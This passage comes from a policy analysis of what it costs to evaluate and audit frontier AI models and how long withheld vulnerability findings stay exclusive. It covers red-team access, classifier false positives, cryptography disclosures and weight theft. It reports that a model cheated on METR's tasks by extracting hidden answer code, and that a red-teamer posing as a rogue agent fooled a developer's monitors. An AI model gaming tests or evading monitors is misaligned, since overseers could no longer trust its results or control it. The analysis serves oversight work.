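| Open-weight models | Reportedly outside the framework | Covered if they pose large-scale risks |

If the Commission had received Amazon's report about a model on sale in Europe, it would normally have asked Anthropic for its test results and perhaps run its own tests. The question of whether weaker models could do the same thing would have come up before anyone lost access. But the process could take weeks or months, and if a jailbreak let people attack power grids, they could do so before it finished.

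The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission generally can't insist on the access to unreleased models that the US framework envisages. Its powers over models also don't cover findings. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak has not put a model on the market, so the Commission cannot use these powers to make that person take the jailbreak down.

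## What do evaluation and review cost at deployment?

A developer that gives officials up to 30 days with a model before anyone else mainly loses time. Testing also uses computing power and expert labour, outside auditors charge fees, and safeguards cost money for as long as the model is on sale. A frontier developer can easily afford these direct costs, though the delay may be a problem. The direct costs are the main obstacle for most others who might want to check a model.

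### Computing

The cheapest kind of evaluation runs a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 runs of AI agents for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. The runs tested nine models on nine benchmarks, which covered coding, web browsing, science and customer service but not cybersecurity.

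The bill was low partly because each combination was generally run only once, and an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer-service test on which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeated runs matter for safety too, but there they can reveal a higher risk than a single run does, because an attacker may need only one success in eight attempts.

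Harder tasks cost far more to evaluate. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can turn advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check, spent $125,606 on 3,069 runs across nine models, or about $41 per run. Open-ended projects cost even more. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of having an agent build an iPhone app at about $1,000, and of Anthropic's experiment in building a compiler at about $20,000. At these prices, it is impractical to repeat open-ended projects hundreds of times.

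### A low score may mean the testers stopped too soon

Testers limit how much computing an agent can use on each task, usually by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of raising this limit in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts at each task and, on most benchmarks, at least ten times the usual limit.

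The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of the researchers work, summarises the results in *More compute, more capability*. On the institute's hacking tasks, the best models with an allowance of 2.5 million tokens had an estimated 80% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on a task that takes about 14 hours. Around 8% of the tasks were solved only by agents with at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed a particular simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million. More computing made little difference on a set of medical questions.

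In the hacking tests, the models learned whether each attempt had succeeded. That is fairly realistic, since an attacker can usually see whether an exploit works. Someone growing a virus might wait days to find out, so the results may not carry over to biology.

Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks, every attempt uses its full token allowance, and a million tokens cost $15, the price of input to Claude Opus 4.1 in September 2025. The total cost would be about $13,000 with an allowance of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and $266,000 with 50 million. Actual costs would differ because agents finish some tasks early, providers discount repeated text, and output costs more than input.

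Testers have reason to do expensive runs even if only rich attackers could afford to do the same today, because the price of a given ability falls by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, according to Cottier in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. An attack that costs $10,000 in computing today might cost $1,000 or less in a year. Cottier thinks thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year, but without it governments would get less warning of what is about to become cheap.

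### Trials with people

Researchers have to recruit beginners to find out how much a model helps them in a laboratory, because a benchmark can't show this. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 people eight weeks of laboratory tasks, including steps involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either language models or only the internet. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), none of the participants had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work, and all took a four-hour course on using language models. The models seemed to help with some steps but made no significant difference to how many people completed all three core tasks.

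One trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a February account from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The writer, who helped run the trial, thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. One leading biology benchmark cost an estimated $2.9 million to create, and benchmarks soon become too easy for new models. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing another model at the same time adds little to the total.

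Time is a bigger difficulty. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. One proposal is to run a trial about every six months and use benchmarks to cover each release in between. This works only if the developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do for weights that people have already downloaded. A trial can also understate the danger. In this trial, 40% of participants never showed the model an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find what went wrong.

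Comparable prices for human trials of hacking are hard to find. Hacking tests require human participants less often, because a program can check whether an agent has broken into a test system. Testers would still need a human trial to learn how much a model helps a beginner attack a real organisation.

### Four levels of outside audit

An audit tests the model and also checks whether the developer's claims are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) defines four levels of audit and estimates their costs "with very high uncertainty".

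| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of the model, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, incident records and staff | About $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
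| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything at level 3, plus the hardware, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new ways of evading the checks |

When Brundage and colleagues wrote, nobody had gone beyond level 1, and they did not consider levels 3 and 4 feasible yet. The cost estimates for those two levels are therefore for audits that nobody had sold. Moving from level 1 to level 2 probably offers the best value, because the auditor can repeat some of the company's tests and ask staff whether they followed the release procedure, instead of mostly having to believe what the company says.

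### How long outside evaluators get

Evaluators have usually had much less time than even a level 1 audit would take. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude for the research and checking only some of the entries. The list omits models with no disclosed testing duration, so it may not be representative.

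| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluating most large-scale risks. GPT-5 came closest to this, as METR received an early version four weeks before release, though the evaluation itself took three weeks.

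*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which evaluators see only what the model writes, from grey-box access to some of its internal workings and white-box access to all of them. Evaluators often get only black-box access. This can still be useful if the developer turns off the safeguards and shows them the model's written reasoning, which helps them tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it.

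Having little time before release mainly prevents evaluators from developing new tests. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. Evaluators can still run their standard tests, but they may not have time to fix a faulty one or investigate a strange result.

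METR's attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how much work a strange result can create. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated that the model could complete software tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust, and concluded from other evidence that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, though METR says the company's review did not change any conclusions.

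Some questions don't suit a test at release, however long the test lasts. METR argues that checking whether a model has learned to evade its developer's monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. In early 2026 it tried this in a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that included their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk. Such assessments also don't have to delay a launch.

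### Government testers

Governments have to hire from the same small pool of experts as developers do. The UK institute is comparatively well staffed. In 2025 it said it had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress had allowed the American institute that became CAISI up to $10 million for 2024.

Headcount limits how many models a government can test properly. If four frontier models come out in eight weeks, a single team that spends 20 business days on each can finish only two. The government then has to add a second team, shorten the tests or let models wait. Hacking, biology and loss of control also require different specialists, so a second team helps only if it has the right expertise. A law that gave officials 30 days with every frontier model would do little good if they had staff for only three of those days.

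### Safeguards after release

A classifier has to screen requests for as long as the model is available, so even a little extra computation per request adds up. The system Anthropic described in 2025 increased computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents a replacement that adds about 1%. It screens everything with a check that takes very little computation and uses signals the model already produces, then sends only suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate classifier.

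The larger burden usually comes from false positives, harmless requests that a classifier blocks by mistake. Anthropic's first system refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, and the new one refused 0.05% during a month of real use on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even the lower rate matters because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of 100 million requests are dangerous. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests would block about 50,000 of them, so even if it caught every dangerous request, 98% of what it blocked would be harmless. Making a classifier stricter to catch a few more attackers could easily interrupt thousands of other people.

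Anthropic accepted far more false positives when it launched Fable 5. It reported at the time that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, counting both correct and mistaken triggers. That average obscures large differences between types of task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that one outside tester saw the model hand about 8% of general tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while another recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

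Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that refining the biology classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology. In August, the company retrained the classifier on more detailed rules and cut biology-related diversions to a weaker model by about 85%. After that, a patient asking about a blood test usually got Fable's answer, but professionals working on virology or molecular design still got the weaker model unless Anthropic had vetted them for looser restrictions. In effect, Anthropic released the model earlier by accepting more false positives, which affected biologists most.

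False positives also become a problem again with each more capable model. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. Its safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5.

### What a 30-day wait costs

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. That is about $185 million a day. If a developer of this size holds back a new model for 30 days, and a tenth of its revenue depends on that model, the delay defers about $550 million in sales, roughly 550 times the cost of a $1 million audit. The tenth is a guess, and the result scales in proportion to it.

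A delayed release can postpone revenue without losing it. Customers who would have bought the new model in June may buy it in July, and many will keep paying for the old one in the meantime. If every sale happened 30 days later, the developer would lose only what it could have earned on the money in that time, which is about $4.5 million at 10% a year.

Some sales would probably be lost to competitors. If the model's successor still arrived on its original date, the delay would also take 30 days off the model's time on sale, and developers now replace their models every few months. If a fifth of the deferred sales disappeared, the developer would lose $110 million in revenue, but less in profit, since it wouldn't have to run the model for those customers.

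A rule that makes every developer wait for evaluation before deployment costs each company less than a voluntary pause, because customers have less reason to switch. Evaluators can also shorten the wait by starting on an unfinished version of the model, as METR did with GPT-5, provided they check that the final model doesn't behave differently.

A developer should weigh these costs against the chance of avoiding an incident. If the wait and the audit together cost $111 million, they break even if they reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by about 1.1 percentage points. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.11 points would be enough. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, and a month of testing that finds nothing may not reduce the risk at all. People outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a cyberattack or an epidemic, so a developer that counts only its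 own losses will wait less than it should.

An incident can also be expensive for the developer. The government's order kept Fable 5 offline for about 18 days in June, which would defer about $330 million at the revenue assumed here. Amazon's researchers reported their jailbreak within two days of the launch, so outside testers might well have found it during another month of review. Anthropic and the government could still have disagreed about how serious it was, but before millions of people were using the model.

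### Who should pay?

An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from a developer. From level 3 upwards, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. METR's account of the biology trial suggests that developers could pay for trials jointly, or that government institutes could run them. A compulsory levy on developers seems the fairest way to fund audits, as long as an independent body spends the money. The companies that create the risk would then pay for checking it, but could not choose a lenient auditor.

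Fixed costs favour large developers. A $1 million audit is less than 0.01% of $17 billion in revenue, but 5% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 million a year. This disadvantage matters less for frontier models, because anyone who can spend hundreds of millions of dollars building one can afford an audit. It matters more for small companies that adapt someone else's open-weight model, and requiring a full audit of every adapted version could drive them out of business. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access and little internal information may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. Regulators could scale the cost of review in the same way.

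The costs also limit who can check a developer's claims. Testing one agent on PaperBench, which asks it to reproduce 20 AI research papers, costs about $9,500. Testing six models three times each would cost more than $150,000. Hugging Face reports that academics, journalists and even government safety institutes now hit budget limits before technical ones. If so, the developer may be the only one who can afford to test a model, even when anyone can access it.

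### Cheaper tests, and what they overlook

Evaluators can save money by running fewer tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that evaluating an agent on a leaderboard's benchmarks typically cost about $800. Keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved reduced the number of tasks by 44–70% and left the ranking of agents nearly unchanged. Tasks that all agents pass or all agents fail provide little information about which agent is better.

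This method works well for choosing a product but poorly for detecting danger. A safety threshold depends on what a model can do, not how it ranks, and Ndzomga found that absolute scores were predicted much less reliably than rankings. The method also drops the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, where a new dangerous ability would first appear.

Stopping runs that look hopeless can also lead evaluators to miss what an agent can do. *EarlyEval* (2026) tries to predict from the start of a run whether an agent will succeed, since one pass through a software benchmark can cost more than $2,200. The savings could be large, as failed runs accounted for 62% of *AutoformBench*'s spending. But AISI's agents solved some hacking tasks only after using tens of millions of tokens, and a predictor trained on weaker models might have stopped those runs. It would make sense to use early stopping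 for routine comparisons and let tests for the most dangerous capabilities run to the end.

Automation can also reduce the work of reading results. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the records of their runs and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks. METR gives away its software for running large evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. Brundage and colleagues expect such tools to make audits cheaper, but warn that auditors may spend the savings on more computing as the risks grow.

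Reusing results would avoid some of the expense. A developer, an academic group and an auditor may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark because the others published only a final score. Hugging Face supports a common format for sharing the full records. Records from ordinary benchmarks can be public, but those from hacking or weapons tests would have to stay among developers and government testers, so an academic group would still have to pay to run its own tests.

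## How long can a withheld finding stay exclusive?

A safety test can produce a dangerous finding. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing what unreleased models could do in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, when they found weaknesses in methods that people already rely on. Both companies told the US government and kept the details secret. The value of that secrecy depends on how soon someone else finds the same weaknesses.

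### What the companies and agencies have said

The two companies made their discoveries independently, according to a joint statement OpenAI posted on December 5, 2026. The flaws are in the mathematics, so fixing a coding error won't remove them. The companies said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

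The companies are withholding their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of discovery. They consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They have also tightened security around their most capable models, since someone who stole the right one could repeat the discovery. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

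The statement does not make clear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, neither had an exclusive finding even before the announcement. If they found different ones, a rival would have to make more than one discovery to find them all.

The NSA had issued its own warning on December 2, urging operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the agency cited discoveries by AI companies that affect encryption now in use. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other US bodies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery.

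### What the press has reported about a pause

The NSA's requests to pause research are less certain because they are known only from press reports. The Financial Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research before rumours about it began. According to a summary in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the NSA wanted only tightly defined teams to do this work, in close coordination with the agency.

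A Turkish account of an Axios story, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, adds Google to the list and says it is not publicly known which companies complied. It also says the three companies had told officials that they could not yet break current encryption but might be close to doing so with enough computing power. The NSA was also reportedly examining unreleased models more extensively than the public knew, and sometimes slowing their development.

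The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the joint statement as a sign that the companies were still running tests. The statement argues against slowing research but does not reveal whether either company has paused. The reports describe requests, not orders, though after the Fable 5 episode a developer would know that officials could use export law.

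### What a vague warning gives away

People started guessing which algorithm was affected as soon as the NSA published its warning. The post-quantum standards replace older public-key methods, chiefly RSA and elliptic curves, which let strangers agree on a secret key or prove their identity online. Advice to adopt the new standards therefore points to those older methods. The joint statement narrowed the search further by ruling out the new standards.

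Several cryptographers suggested an elliptic curve called P-256, which the NSA had dropped from its recommendations in 2015, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Google announced on December 4 that after March 15 Chrome would show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates, the files that prove a website is genuine, depend on P-256. Mozilla is also moving away from the curve but said it had no inside information, so its decision is not independent evidence of a weakness. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, saw no sign that either company believed anyone could break P-256 in practice.

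Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had been briefed by AI companies. According to Gongora's *Digital security*, when Prince was asked on X what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography". This may have been a clue or just cautious advice, since the world was already planning to replace both. Either way, a rival laboratory can decide where to direct its computing time, because it now has a short list of targets and good reason to think that an AI model can find something.

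Sharing a finding privately can also start rumours. In November, Anthropic showed several outside cryptographers other results about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) describes how speculation spread before Anthropic published them. On November 29 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed, posted a hash of one paper's title. By 7:10 the next morning someone had recovered the title, according to a timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. A good hash can't be reversed, but anyone can hash guessed titles until one matches. Adding a long string of secret random characters to the title before hashing it would have prevented this.

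Anthropic released the lattice papers that evening, and a group of more than 20 cryptographers found that the attack fell far short of breaking the current standards. One critic, Elliot Glazer, blamed the weeks of secrecy for unnecessary panic. He described the effect fairly, but Anthropic had good reason to let outside experts check the results before publishing them.

### The case for secrecy and the case against a pause

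The main reason to withhold the new weaknesses is that replacing cryptography is slow. The US government has moved its own deadline up from 2035 to 2030. Some equipment has cryptography built into its hardware, and MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that owners may be unable to update it after purchase. Progress is also uneven. Cloudflare says 73% of human traffic reaching its network already has post-quantum encryption, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. But a little more than half of certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key.

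Secrecy protects digital signatures better than encrypted data. The NSA warns that adversaries are already recording encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If one of the weaknesses allows decryption, an adversary who finds it can read a message recorded today, even if the sender has since stopped using the old method. An attacker who learns to forge certificates or other digital signatures gains little if everyone has already stopped accepting them.

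The joint statement argues against a pause by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her point is a reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but not a reason to publish them, and the companies are looking without publishing. A pause by American companies would leave foreign laboratories free to continue.

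Withholding a finding would also delay research that defenders need. Anthropic's lattice papers lowered the company's long-term confidence in the type of lattice behind two of the new standards and raised its confidence in another type. Anyone choosing a replacement would want to know that before installing it in millions of devices. The cryptographers who reviewed the papers asked AI companies to share what the companies had tried and which systems had resisted attack. Matthew Green, another cryptographer, argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was already choosing new methods (quoted in Willison, 2026).

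The NSA could reply that every new weakness is another secret that may leak before anyone has dealt with the last one. Restricting the work to small teams, as the agency reportedly asked, would reduce that risk without stopping the research. This seems better than a complete pause, as long as the teams are allowed to tell the people who design the replacements what they learn.

### A simple model of exclusivity

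Commey's formula for one group's chance of obtaining a substitute extends to several rivals. If *n* other groups work independently and each finds the same thing at a constant rate of *r* per month, the chance that none has found it after *t* months is e^(−nrt).

If four other groups could each rediscover a finding at a rate of 0.05 per month, the chance that it stays exclusive for six months is e^(−1.2), or about 30%. It has an even chance of staying exclusive for about three and a half months. The exponent is the product of the number of groups, the rate and the time, so halving the time needed for repairs helps as much as halving the number of rivals, and the holder of the finding has more control over the repairs.

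The assumption of independence is doubtful because the groups read the same papers and use similar models, so a finding that is easy for one is probably easy for the others. Suppose half of all findings are easy, with a rate of 0.10 for each group, and the other half are so hard that no rival will find them. The average rate is still 0.05, but the chance of exclusivity lasting six months rises to about 55%. Once one rival has found it, however, the holder knows the finding is easy, and the chance that the other three groups will miss it for another six months is only 17%. If OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weakness, they would have reason to worry that other groups will soon find it too.

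The rate can also change. If an announcement after two months shows everyone where to look and doubles the rate, the original 30% falls to 14%. If the rate climbs steadily from 0.05 to 0.10 over the six months because AI models are improving, the 30% falls to 17%. The model also treats all rivals alike, although a university group that reports a weakness to the system's owner does much less harm than a criminal group that uses it.

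### How often people found the same flaw before AI

Two studies from 2017 measured how often different people find the same software flaw, with quite different results. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 exploits that their owners had kept private, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) still cite this figure in *SoK*. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris at Harvard examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and Android, and found that 15–20% had a second discoverer within a year.

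The RAND flaws came from specialists who wanted to use them, so they were probably harder to find than average. Ablon and Bogart could also count a rediscovery only if it became public, so a flaw that a foreign spy agency had also found and kept secret still looked exclusive. The Harvard team counted duplicate reports about popular products, where many people were searching the same places for the same rewards. Its figure is more relevant to a jailbreak of a popular chatbot, and RAND's to a deliberately hidden weakness.

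If the rates were constant, these estimates would imply that secrets usually last for years.

| Assumption | Still exclusive after 3 months | Still exclusive after 12 months | Even chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 5.7% a year | 99% | 94% | 12 years |
| Harvard, 15–20% a year | 95–96% | 80–85% | 3–4 years |
| Four groups, 0.05 a month each | 55% | 9% | 3.5 months |

Assuming a constant rate of rediscovery can mislead. In the Harvard data, about 14% of the Android flaws had a second discoverer within 60 days and 20% within 90 days, but the share barely rose over the following month. People often examine the same code at the same time, and once the developer fixes a flaw, there is nothing left to rediscover. An embargo is therefore most at risk in its first few weeks.

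### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Mathematical discoveries have also stayed secret for years. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a second in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published essentially Williamson's method in 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced essentially Cocks's method, now known as RSA. GCHQ did not disclose its earlier work until 1997.

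GCHQ was therefore two to four years ahead on the methods and six years ahead on the basic idea. Few people outside government worked on cryptography then, and none had an AI model to help, so a similar discovery would probably stay exclusive for less time today.

Differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, stayed secret for longer. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974, while they were designing a US encryption standard, and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Academics published it around 1990. In the meantime the public had some protection, because IBM had designed the standard to resist the attack. The NSA's current advice to adopt post-quantum methods also offers a remedy without the mathematics of the attack. But this time the weak methods are already in use, so every system owner has to replace them.

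### Duplicate discoveries with AI

AI tools are already leading different people to the same software flaws. Willy Tarreau, who handles security reports for the Linux kernel, said that reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, most of them correct (quoted in Willison, 2026). Every day, he said, two people using the same or slightly different tools were reporting the same bug, which had never happened before.

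In May the kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds, complained that duplicate reports had made the private security list almost unmanageable. The kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, says that several researchers find the same bugs with AI at once, "often on the same day". According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, the documentation now requires people to report such bugs publicly. A participant on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) explained the reasoning. A well-meaning person who runs the same tool will send the maintainers a duplicate report, but an attacker who runs it will attack while the maintainers are still keeping the embargo.

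These accounts do not give a rediscovery rate, because nobody has counted the flaws that only one person found. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *HoF-Bench*. They took 95 flaws that their company's AI system had discovered in eight open-source projects and asked ten small, cheap models to find them again. The best model found 65, and the ten together found 85. Twelve passes over the code, split among three inexpensive models, found 70 flaws for $66.

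The test made rediscovery easier than it would be in practice because the researchers told each model which files to examine. A typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code, which is common in web applications, but only 31% of those in C code, which is used in basic infrastructure such as OpenSSL. A withheld flaw in infrastructure code might therefore stay exclusive for longer.

In at least one case in cryptography, someone else made a similar finding before the first was published. Claude Mythos Preview found a way to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that nobody uses yet. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that this required about $100,000 and 60 hours of work. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published on July 28. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), someone else had by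 then written a paper, dated July 17, with a different and weaker attack on HAWK, and a forum post later attributed that attack to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

This is only one case, and many people were looking for attacks on HAWK. Earlier research had shown what kind of symmetry an attacker would need, and the US standards agency had asked for closer study of that part of the design. But many people are now looking for attacks on elliptic curves too.

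Attackers also do not yet seem to have gained much from AI's ability to find software flaws. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and that open-weight models could find and confirm flaws without human help within months of closed models doing so. But they found no noticeable change in the time between disclosure and the first attack. Public records can miss attackers who use a flaw quietly, but if attackers were routinely rediscovering withheld flaws, some sign of it would probably have appeared by now.

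### When is delay worth its cost?

Suppose that publishing a finding today would let attackers do $10 billion of damage, and that owners are replacing 8% of the exposed systems each month. Another month of secrecy would then save $800 million, but only if no attacker already has the finding. If one does, silence makes things worse, because owners don't know which systems to replace first. Say this costs $500 million a month. If *p* is the chance that the finding is still exclusive, waiting makes sense while

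*p* × 800 > (1 − *p*) × 500

which means while *p* is above about 38%. With four rival groups at the rate used earlier, *p* falls below that after a little under five months. At the Harvard rate it takes four to six years. The dollar figures are invented, but the comparison shows how much the decision depends on the rediscovery rate, which nobody has measured for discoveries like these.

The value of secrecy also depends on whether the owners of affected systems are fixing the weakness. If they aren't, a month of secrecy only postpones the damage. Delay can still be worthwhile for a finding such as a recipe for a pathogen, where publication would give defenders no quick remedy. But when people can fix a weakness, keeping it secret without fixing it wastes the time before others discover it.

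In the cryptography case, the government and the companies have tried to start the repairs without publishing the mathematics. Their warning probably made rediscovery more likely, but within two days it also prompted Google to set a date for dropping P-256. The benefit seems to outweigh the added risk. The companies' own migration should be finished in about seven months, and if four rivals each rediscover the finding at a rate of 0.05 a month, there is a 25% chance that it stays secret that long. The chance that it stays secret until the federal deadline in 2030 is practically zero, and even at the Harvard rate it is only about even.

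Banks and government agencies therefore shouldn't rely on secrecy to protect them until 2030. The companies could help by naming the affected algorithms well before they publish the methods. Confirming the experts' guess about P-256 would tell attackers little they don't already suspect. If the guess is wrong, many organisations are now hurrying to replace P-256 when the finding affects something else.

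## Do copyable model weights defeat exclusive control?

Keeping the cryptographic weaknesses secret depends on keeping control of the models that found them. A developer can lose that control if a thief copies the weights, or if a competitor trains a new model on the old one's outputs (distillation). Someone else may also release the weights of an equally capable model, even if the developer guards its own well.

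### Served models and copies

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse, fix safeguards for every customer at once, or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that releasing the weights permanently removes these options.

CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But it added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

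Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can watch for misuse and add its own classifier. A customer who objects can switch to another host or download the weights.

### How long it takes to move a terabyte

A model with a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, takes up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed in a data centre, can transfer the file in about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, the transfer takes about three months.

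Developers can therefore make theft much harder by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun doing this. Even a limit that only slows a thief helps, because a transfer that takes weeks gives security staff time to notice it. The stolen model would also be out of date by the time the transfer finished.

Setting the limit is difficult in practice. If a company's models write a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, its customers receive four terabytes of text a day, several times the size of the weights. A limit on the company's total traffic would therefore be useless, so the company has to limit each group of machines separately and check that what leaves them is text. A thief can also shrink the file by storing the weights less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. These measures don't stop an employee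 who walks out with a disk, or an intruder who reaches the fast connections that the company uses to move weights between its data centres.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag by finding when a public closed model first matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Since 2024, the lag at release has mostly been between two and six months.

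Other groups have used different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has its own general index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of it for hacking. AISI and CAISI have run their own hacking tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports CAISI's newer estimate, for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mozilla based its estimate on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

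| Source of the estimate | Published in 2026 | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4–7 months |
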